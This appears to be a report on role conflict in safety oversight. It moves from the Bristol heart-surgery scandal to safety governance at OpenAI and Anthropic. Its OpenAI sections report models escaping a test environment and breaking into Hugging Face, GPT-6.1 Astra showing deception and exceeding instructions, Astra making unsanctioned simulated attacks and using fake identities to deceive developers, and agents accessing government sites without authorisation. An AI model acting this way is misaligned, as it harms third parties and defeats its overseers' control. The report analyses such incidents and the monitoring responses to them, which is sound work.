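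### Heart surgery on children in Bristol

At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, one of the senior managers responsible for doctors' standards was a surgeon whose own results were in question.

From 1984 to 1995 the Bristol Royal Infirmary was a specialist centre for heart operations on babies, where two surgeons, James Wisheart and Janardan Dhasmana, operated. Ian Kennedy, a professor of health law, led a public inquiry into this surgery from 1998 to 2001. Its report, *Learning from Bristol* (2001), estimates that between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more children under the age of one died after open-heart surgery than would have died at a typical unit in England. In five of the seven years from 1988 to 1994, the death rate for such children was roughly double the rate elsewhere. The inquiry also concluded that about a third of the children who had open-heart surgery at Bristol received less than adequate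 care.

In the summer of 1990, Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, wrote to John Roylance, the head of the local health authority, saying that the unit had one of the worst records in the country. Roylance had joined the hospital as a radiologist in 1964 and moved into management 20 years later. He declined to pursue the matter, according to The Independent's *Bristol heart inquiry*, and soon afterwards Wisheart warned Bolsin not to do anything like it again.

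In 1991 Roylance became chief executive of the new organisation that ran the city's main hospitals. Wisheart became its medical director the following year, while remaining a leading surgeon in the heart unit. A colleague who thought Wisheart's results were poor could therefore complain to Wisheart himself, in either role, or to Roylance, who would probably ask Wisheart. BBC News reported that Kennedy criticised Roylance for relying too heavily on Wisheart.

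This arrangement could fail without anyone lying. Surgeons operate on few children with any one condition, so bad results may be due to chance. Suppose 20% of children die after a certain operation at other hospitals, and a surgeon performs it five times in a year. Even if he is as good as surgeons elsewhere, there is a 26% chance that at least two of the five children will die, a death rate of 40% or more. He can honestly believe that the year was unlucky, or that his patients were unusually ill.

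A high death rate becomes much harder to explain by luck as the number of operations grows. The General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses British doctors, examined 15 operations that Wisheart had performed for one heart defect and found that nine of the children had died. At a normal death rate of 20%, fewer than one surgeon in a thousand would lose that many patients by chance. This is only a rough guide, because the true comparison depends on how ill the children were. At some point between the fifth operation and the fifteenth, somebody should have stopped the surgery and asked for an outside review. The surgeon is the person least able to choose that point fairly, because he would be admitting that earlier patients might have lived.

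Kennedy's panel said the hospital was "awash with data", enough to raise questions from the late 1980s. It blamed poor organisation, a lack of national standards and a culture in which a few individuals had too much control. It did not regard the doctors as bad or uncaring people. When he presented the findings to Parliament, the health secretary, Alan Milburn, agreed that the tragedy had deeper causes than the actions of a few senior doctors and managers (Hansard, 2001).

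That broader explanation is reasonable, but the choice of medical director also mattered a great deal. A director from another specialty would have had no results of his own to defend. He would have known less about heart surgery, but he would only have needed to notice that several colleagues were worried and call in a surgeon from another city to judge the technique.

The hospital might also have looked well led by the measures in the statistical studies, since its chief executive and the person in charge of medical standards were both doctors. Those measures are based on the number of doctors, and don't show whether the doctors are reviewing other people's work or their own.

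### Roylance's appeal

In January 1995 the doctors met to discuss whether Dhasmana should operate on a small boy, Joshua Loveday. Bolsin objected, and a doctor at the Department of Health had already urged Roylance to reconsider. Roylance left the decision to the clinicians. The operation went ahead, and Joshua died.

In 1998 the GMC found Roylance, Wisheart and Dhasmana guilty of serious professional misconduct. It took away Roylance's and Wisheart's right to practise and barred Dhasmana from operating on children for three years.

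Roylance appealed to the Privy Council, which heard appeals from the GMC at the time. Medical Law Reports' *Roylance v General Medical Council* (1999) lists the questions before the three judges. The most important was whether a doctor could commit professional misconduct outside clinical work. Roylance had been running a hospital and had not treated any of the children. He argued that any failings of his were those of an administrator.

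The judges rejected this and upheld the penalty. They held that misconduct has to be linked to the profession of medicine, but that the link can exist even when a doctor is not treating a patient. Roylance was a registered doctor in charge of a hospital, and he knew that children there might be in danger. Doing purely administrative work did not release him from a doctor's duty to protect patients.

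The ruling is the opposite of Jerry Mason's advice to Robert Lund on the night before the Challenger launch, which was to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. A doctor who becomes a manager still has his medical duties, and the GMC can punish him for neglecting them. A doctor in a combined post can therefore resist pressure from the board by truthfully saying that he could lose his licence if he gave way.

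Roylance's position had some merit. A radiologist who overrules heart surgeons on a surgical question could also do harm, and hospitals generally want managers to leave clinical decisions to the people who understand them. But the duty the judges upheld was to take serious warnings seriously, and he could have met it without surgical expertise by pausing the operations while someone independent looked at the results.

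The ruling applied to Roylance only because he was a doctor. The GMC could have done nothing to an accountant who ignored the same letters as chief executive. It acted years after the deaths, and the duty had not been enough to make Roylance act at the time. An AI company's safety lead has no licence to lose, so she has neither the burden nor the protection of such a duty.

### Different failures and different remedies

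The most common remedy for a combined post is to split it. These cases suggest that splitting helps with some failures much more than others.

Equitable's directors lacked a second opinion from someone with authority. If Equitable had split the posts in 1991 and chosen an actuary from outside Ranson's circle, the directors would have had someone else to ask, and someone who had not designed the policy might have read Soundy's memo. Splitting the posts in 1997 achieved little because Headdon had already defended the policy against Soundy four years earlier.

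Credit Suisse had already separated its risk and business posts, but the people in the risk posts had adopted the business's aim of keeping the client. More risk managers would not have helped if they had also adopted that aim. A fixed consequence for exceeding a limit might have helped, such as a rule that a client who stays over the limit for ten days cannot open new positions unless a named executive from outside the business signs an exception. The executive might still have signed, but the exception would have been in his name.

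The problem at Bristol was that the medical director had to judge his own surgery. Even a manager who is an excellent judge of other surgeons' work may be the wrong person to do that. A hospital can keep the combined post and send any question about the medical director's own patients to an outside surgeon. The safety lead would also need an outside reviewer if someone questioned a model whose launch she had approved, because finding a fault in the model would mean finding a fault in her earlier decision.

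The experts also seem to have differed in how much they believed in what they were doing. Equitable's managers were convinced that their bonus policy was fair, and they persuaded a High Court judge. Bristol's surgeons had a series of explanations, each plausible for a while. If asked whether they felt torn between two duties, the experts in both places would probably have sincerely said no. At Credit Suisse the breaches were visible on screen, and many of the people involved knew that the client was over its limits. They are closer to the auditors in Eller's experiment, who recognised the duty to report a fraud but expected an ambitious colleague to neglect it.

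Outsiders can sometimes trace what happens to a warning, even though they cannot see what an expert believes. At Equitable, the junior actuary's memo went to the man whose policy it criticised. At Credit Suisse, limits stayed breached for months while staff discussed how to measure them. At Bristol, a surgeon warned the person who had complained about his unit. A board could check an AI company for the same signs by choosing a few safety objections from the past year and finding out who received each one, whether that person had a stake in the answer, and what had changed a month later.

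## How safety leadership has worked at OpenAI

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff many times, and the authority to stop a model has changed hands as a result.

### Sutskever, Leike and the first Preparedness heads

In 2023, Ilya Sutskever held a degree of formal power that few safety experts have had inside a company. He was OpenAI's chief scientist, co-led a team working on how to control future AI systems, and sat on the board. On 17 November 2023, he and three other directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Sutskever said he regretted his part in the decision, and Altman was back within a week. The episode showed that a board vote has little power when staff can reverse it by threatening to leave, though it was not a clean test of a safety expert's veto because the directors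 did not give safety as their reason.

Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, could stop very little. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its members to other research groups.

The Preparedness team, which assesses whether models could contribute to a catastrophe such as a biological attack, also changed leaders. Aleksander Madry led it from October 2023. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over.

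### Safety under a research executive

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and became head of safety systems in 2024. He was responsible for work on model behaviour and tests for dangerous capabilities. His departure became public in July 2026, along with a reorganisation that Stan (2026) describes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead.

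Glaese holds a combined post if research at OpenAI counts as delivery, and it probably should, since the research organisation trains the models that the company sells. She also has a background in safety. In 2022, at DeepMind, she was first author of a paper on training a chatbot to follow rules.

Jain's post is harder to classify because her title includes no commercial duty, but she reports through an executive who is also responsible for research. She started as interim head while the company looked for a permanent one. An interim head who wants the permanent job has a reason not to annoy the people making the appointment.

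In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), the newspaper said senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological risk and for hacking. OpenAI denied having disbanded the team, but the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

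Nobody disputes that each kind of danger now has its own senior person responsible for it, and it appears that no one lost their job. The two accounts differ on whether these people still form a team.

Whether anyone considers the dangers together matters more than the word. Suppose a model falls just short of the worrying level in both biology and hacking. The person responsible for each area could reasonably pass it, but someone who wants to steal a dangerous pathogen's genetic sequence and then make the pathogen needs both skills. Constantin concluded that no single team had an overview of all the risks any more. By OpenAI's account, Jain does have one, but an executive with many other duties has less time to look for such combinations than a dedicated team.

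### Who decides on a release

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation and decides whether to release the model, so the company's internal safety experts have only an advisory role in releases, whatever their titles. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

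They have a more direct power over training. In the summer of 2026, some of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI did not find out for a week, according to Fortune (2026). It then introduced a new alarm system, which its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

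This reverses the burden of proof that Robert Lund faced on the night before the Challenger launch, because the run stops if there is doubt. The rule's weak point is possible disagreement among the three teams that receive the alert. OpenAI's description does not specify what happens if the research team thinks the alarm is false and the safety team disagrees. Someone would have to settle that in half an hour, perhaps at night, and Glaese is the obvious person to call because she is responsible for both teams.

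### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up the committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left it that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee's remit covers far more than catastrophic risks. Fortune (2025) reported that the four-person panel can halt the release of a system it finds unsafe, which could include a chatbot that harms users' mental health or one that helps somebody build a weapon.

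The committee gained importance in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. The nonprofit that had founded OpenAI kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The plan had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who obtained several promises about safety. Delaware's attorney general said the committee would remain part of the nonprofit's board and could stop the release of a new product, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

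OpenAI also agreed that, on safety and security issues, the corporation's board must consider only the company's mission and not stockholders' financial interests. The California Attorney General's 2025 agreement with OpenAI applies this rule to the committee's decisions too. The campaign group Not for Private Gain (2026) regards the rule as the most important of the 20 concessions that the two states won.

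Under the rule, a director cannot properly oppose a delay because it would cost the company money. But the rule removes less role conflict than it seems to, because directors can still argue for a launch by appealing to OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human work) benefits everyone. They can say that a delay would let a less careful company get ahead, or would keep a useful medical tool from patients. These may be good arguments, but they support the same decision as the financial one, so an outsider could not easily tell which had persuaded the board.

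The committee's independence from management is another problem. At the time of the restructuring, the boards of the nonprofit and the corporation had the same members except for Kolter, who sat only on the nonprofit's, so the other committee members were overseeing a company they also helped direct. Delaware required a partial remedy. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the corporation's board. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

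On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before that deadline, Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. While working at OpenAI, Christiano helped develop a standard method of training chatbots from human ratings. He left in 2021 and later founded a research centre that studies whether AI models could threaten the people who build them.

He gave his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He believes that AI may soon automate AI research, and that the resulting speed-up could produce systems far more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because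 he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

Christiano also wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. It is sensible to judge the committee the same way. A respected critic on a board can improve its decisions, but he also makes the company look better whether or not he wins any arguments. Unlike an employee, Christiano has no research executive setting his pay or next assignment, but he sees much less of the daily work.

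### Three delayed models

OpenAI has publicly held back at least three models for safety reasons since the middle of 2025.

In July 2025 Altman postponed an open-weight model that OpenAI had planned to launch the following week. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a company cannot withdraw it after release as it could an ordinary chatbot. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, who was leading the research on the model, as saying "This one can't be deprecated". OpenAI released the model in August.

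OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in 2026. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its framework, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks following the Hugging Face break-in, and it kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August.

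On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level but judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave each model very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The first customers got access on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A spokesperson told Fortune that the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks".

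At the end of September, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, calls the decision a delay, while Ray says OpenAI would not release the model. The accounts differ partly in wording, since OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model.

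The committee's part in these decisions is hard to see. Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian report on Christiano's appointment, writes that it has the final say on releases such as GPT-6 Astra, so it presumably at least let that one go ahead. But neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's August account of its training pause mentions the committee. Altman announced the 2025 delay, and Jain explained the one in September 2026. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's security incidents when Christiano joined.

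A committee can influence a company without ever using its veto, because managers who expect a refusal will fix a model before they submit it. A committee that approves everything also has no vetoes on record, so outsiders cannot distinguish the two by that record alone.

### People who left

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic in October 2026. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) summarises his argument. Robinson wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, but that this approach no longer worked as AI became more capable. He pointed to the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during tests. He described his former colleagues as smart people who tried to make good choices, in a company that "sprints from one launch to the next".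 He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup so that one human mistake cannot cause a disaster.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. The improved monitoring answers part of Robinson's criticism, since monitoring is one of the layers he wanted. The reply doesn't really answer his complaint about pace, although OpenAI had shelved a model days before his essay appeared.

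OpenAI fired three other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a separate dispute over confidential information. They gave their side in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the board committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory body. They denied leaking information to a news site about new types of model that would be harder to monitor. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, in the Hugging Face investigation, and they wrote that he had tried to follow policies that the company was still developing. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, and they said board members and senior executives knew about it. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email because IT staff had failed to remove her access to an executive's inbox, and she reported it within minutes.

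An outsider cannot judge the dismissals from a letter by the people dismissed, and a company may have reasons it cannot publish. But by the researchers' account, they faced role ambiguity because their work required them to share information with outsiders and nobody had clearly written down how much they could share. They asked OpenAI to set out those rules, which would be worth doing even if all three dismissals were justified. Staff who don't know what they may tell an outside auditor will tell the auditor less, so a board committee that relies on the audit will also learn less.

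Former employees supply much of the public evidence about OpenAI, and they are not a random sample of its safety staff. Suppose a company has 200 safety staff, of whom 20 are alarmed and 180 are satisfied. If half of the alarmed staff and one in twenty of the satisfied staff leave, 10 of the 19 leavers are alarmed, compared with a tenth of the original staff. Satisfied leavers are also much less likely to write an essay about leaving. In 2024 there was some bias in the other direction, because until May OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, with their shares at stake.

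Current staff speak less often, and when they do, as Jain did about GPT-6.1 Astra, they usually speak for the company. One exception is a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which 394 OpenAI employees signed, according to the three dismissed researchers. So people who quit are not the only ones concerned about speed. But signing probably took little courage, since Altman himself had called for the industry to slow down.

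### Does merging safety with research help?

People who favour the July 2026 merger can argue that a safety team outside research gets involved too late. By the time it receives a finished model, the company has spent the money and promised a release date, so the team can only add filters or object. The Hugging Face break-in strengthens this argument because it happened during testing, before any release decision. A safety executive inside research can change how a model is trained or stop the training. OpenAI did both after the merger, and accepted that monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

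The merger may not explain the tighter controls, because the break-in happened within weeks of it and would have forced most companies to tighten theirs under any organisation chart. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's better behaviour to "several long-running alignment workstreams", which included changes to the earliest stage of training. If the work was long-running, much of it must have begun under the old structure, when Heidecke still ran safety systems. Safety researchers evidently did not need to report to Glaese to influence training, though reporting to her may have made it easier.

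The opposing argument is that a safety lead has to tell the research organisation when its model is not good enough, but since the merger she reports to a research executive who can decide her budget, her pay and whether she keeps her job. Boeing's authorised engineers were in a similar position. This conflict can matter even if the safety lead is honest. In the valuation experiments described earlier, people on a flat fee still favoured their own side in private.

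Some evidence from GPT-6 Astra fits the worry that OpenAI's safety assessors are too close to the product. OpenAI called it "our most aligned model to date" on 1 September. On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that the model had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. In some cases it created fake identities to deceive software developers. Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. The institute also used different tests from OpenAI's, so both findings can be correct, and an entirely independent safety team could have missed the same behaviour. Even so, OpenAI's overall verdict was more favourable than an outsider's.

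The strongest evidence that the merger did not simply silence OpenAI's safety staff is the company's decision not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI announced the decision on the eve of its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to a rival's models. Jackson rejects the idea that it was a publicity stunt, partly because investors were already reacting badly to talk of danger. But launching a deceptive model that week would have been reckless even for a company that cared only about money, because OpenAI had recently disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and its president was due at a White House meeting on AI the day after the announcement.

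The decision also doesn't show who would win an argument. Jain's public statements don't describe any disagreement with Glaese or Chen. If all three wanted to hold the model back, the structure made no difference. The merger would be tested if Jain wanted six more weeks on a later model, the research leaders thought it was ready, and nobody outside the company was watching. OpenAI could record each such disagreement and let the board committee see the record.

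On present evidence, merging the two makes sense for training, where safety staff need to be involved when researchers choose what to reward. It makes much less sense for deciding whether a finished model is safe to release, because the safety lead would be judging her own department's work. Kolter's committee could provide an independent judgment, since it does not report to Chen. In 2024, however, OpenAI said that company leadership would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. If that is still the arrangement, doubts on Jain's team may reach the directors only after research executives have summarised them. The committee could fix this fairly easily by hearing from Jain and her testers without their managers present.

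## How safety leadership has worked at Anthropic

At Anthropic, a research executive has himself held the top safety post, whereas OpenAI's head of safety reports to a research executive. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they did so mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, though some of her sources said personal conflicts also played a part. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and its shares began trading in November 2026, so the founders now combine safety and executive roles at a large public company.

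### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, requires the company to have a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the current version (2026), this officer approves decisions about developing and releasing models, reviews major contracts, makes sure safety work has enough resources, handles reports of breaches, and interprets the policy where it is unclear.

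Every three to six months, Anthropic's specialists write a Risk Report on the company's models. The officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, receive it and together make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. The policy has no rule for disagreements between them. It is most naturally read as requiring both to approve, which would give the officer a veto, but nobody outside the company knows whether an officer has ever used one.

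In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which announced the appointment, names Sam McCandlish, also a co-founder and then chief technology officer, as his predecessor. The current policy does not name the officer, and neither does the cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares, so neither document confirms that Kaplan still has the job.

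Kaplan's appointment had clear advantages. He could understand an odd test result better than almost anyone Anthropic could hire, and an impatient sales executive would find it hard to intimidate a founder. But he would also be judging models that his research had helped produce, at a company he had helped build. Anthropic's directors have two people to ask about danger, one more than Equitable Life's directors had, but in 2024 both were founders.

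Some of the people who write and approve the policy are also related. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that Holden Karnofsky, an AI safety researcher, had joined to work on the policy and reported to Kaplan. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and the sister of Dario Amodei, the chief executive. The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board, which Daniela Amodei chairs, approves them. Karnofsky had worked on AI risk for years, and his arguments may well be right. Still, the policy bars anyone with a relative at Anthropic from reviewing its Risk Reports, a rule that would exclude Karnofsky and both Amodeis.

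### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk "below acceptable levels". Anthropic replaced it with a new version on 24 February 2026 and has since amended that version four times.

| | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
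| If safeguards are not ready | Restrict release and pause further training | Delay only under stated conditions about competitors; otherwise "strongly consider" a pause |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people |
| Board and trust | Informed before the company goes ahead | Informed promptly after approval; must approve if the case relies heavily on what competitors are doing |
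| Threshold for AI that does AI research | Two levels, starting with a model that can replace an entry-level researcher | One level: replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, or doubling the pace of AI progress |

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one careful company stops while the others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

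Its other reason bears on role conflict. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, explains that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. An officer who knows that his signature could stop the company has a strong reason to find the evidence inconclusive. Removing these consequences makes it easier for him to report a danger honestly, but it also makes the report less useful, because the company can now describe a high risk and continue anyway.

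On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that its latest model could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the rewrite removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. The timing fits two explanations. Anthropic's experts may have learned that the threshold was too low as models approached it, or they may have dropped it because keeping it was about to become expensive.

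Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks and might lead other companies to weaken their own policies. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress. But it kept all its existing safeguards, and its Risk Reports cover models that it uses only internally, which no other frontier AI company covered in such a structured way.

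They also pointed out that the old commitment was weaker than it looked, because a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. They concluded that it was better to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise the company would not keep. That is a fair argument for rewriting the promise, but it does not explain why the rewrite gave outsiders so little new power to say no. Williams and Freund themselves suggested requiring the board's approval before Anthropic releases models above a certain capability, which would have placed little burden on the company.

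### The trust, the founders and the staff

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the main check outside management. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the original 2023 design, in which five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic would eventually elect most of its board. The trust now has that power and can also remove the directors it elects.

Since 29 April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval when choosing reviewers. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not asked for a review of the August 2026 report. The trustees may have seen no need, because the outside evaluator METR was already reviewing part of it.

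The trust's strongest power over safety decisions applies only when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger competitors already create. Both the board and the trust must then approve the Risk Report. A veto makes sense here because a company under pressure will find that argument very tempting. But the chief executive and the officer write the justification, so they have a lot of influence over whether it appears to rely on competitors. OpenAI's board committee, by comparison, can halt any release it finds unsafe.

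The seven founders own a company that holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not elect. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a critical reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

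Under founder control, ordinary shareholders cannot vote out a safety officer for delaying a launch, but he can still face pressure from the founders' own ambitions. If he is also a founder, he reports to people who have shared his plans and risks since 2021.

Employees can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, and at least one of the executives who receive such reports must not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. A report about the officer's own conduct can go to a board member. At Bristol, by contrast, a doctor worried about the medical director's surgery had nobody suitable to tell. Anthropic also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 employees must receive the full Risk Report, though until July 2026 all staff with regular clearance were supposed to see it. The reporting channels are weak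 because they only cover breaches of the policy, which has allowed more since February. A researcher who thinks a release is reckless has nothing to report if the policy allows it.

### A factor of two

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. There it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

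METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

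METR also made its own estimate, over 11 weeks and with about 15 staff interviews, and found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. With that much uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful, so "not yet" reflected a choice of wording more than a measured result. Outsiders cannot check much further, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers speed up.

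The difference between the two versions is useful evidence about role conflict. Agents in the valuation experiments slanted their figures even in private, whereas Anthropic recorded its doubt privately and published a firmer statement. That looks more like pressure on what to publish than a sincere change of belief, although someone may have cut the doubtful passage just to protect confidential figures.

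On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows either basis. The declaration counts in Anthropic's favour because it alarmed people just before the share sale and makes outside review compulsory for heavily redacted reports. But a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose such things, and METR's findings had just made it awkward for Anthropic to stay silent.

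### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He resigned in September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon thought the safety work was inadequate given the pressure around it but did not call it fake. Coxon also thought that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

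Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to ensure that AI far more capable than people reliably does what they intend.

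Leading a safety team at Anthropic has evidently not made Hubinger think the danger from AI is small or keep quiet about it. He and Coxon roughly agree about how dangerous AI is, but disagree about whether working at Anthropic reduces the danger. So if a job at Anthropic biases someone's judgment, it is more likely to affect their view of how much good the company does than their view of how dangerous AI is, and testing models cannot correct a bias about the company.

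Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that, days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety declared in a published statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed. Anthropic has clearly lost the trust of some former allies, though few of its outside critics can have seen how it makes decisions.

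### What safety has cost Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic offered a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, so that they could use its hacking ability to secure their software before attackers had anything similar. In June it began selling a model of the same class to everyone, with added safeguards. Anthropic therefore gave up about two months of general sales of its best model.

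On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it had decided that the model needed better alignment and security than it could then provide. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he wrote that no incident had prompted this. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

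Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But if Anthropic's rivals keep training, the delay could hurt the company a good deal while slowing the field very little.

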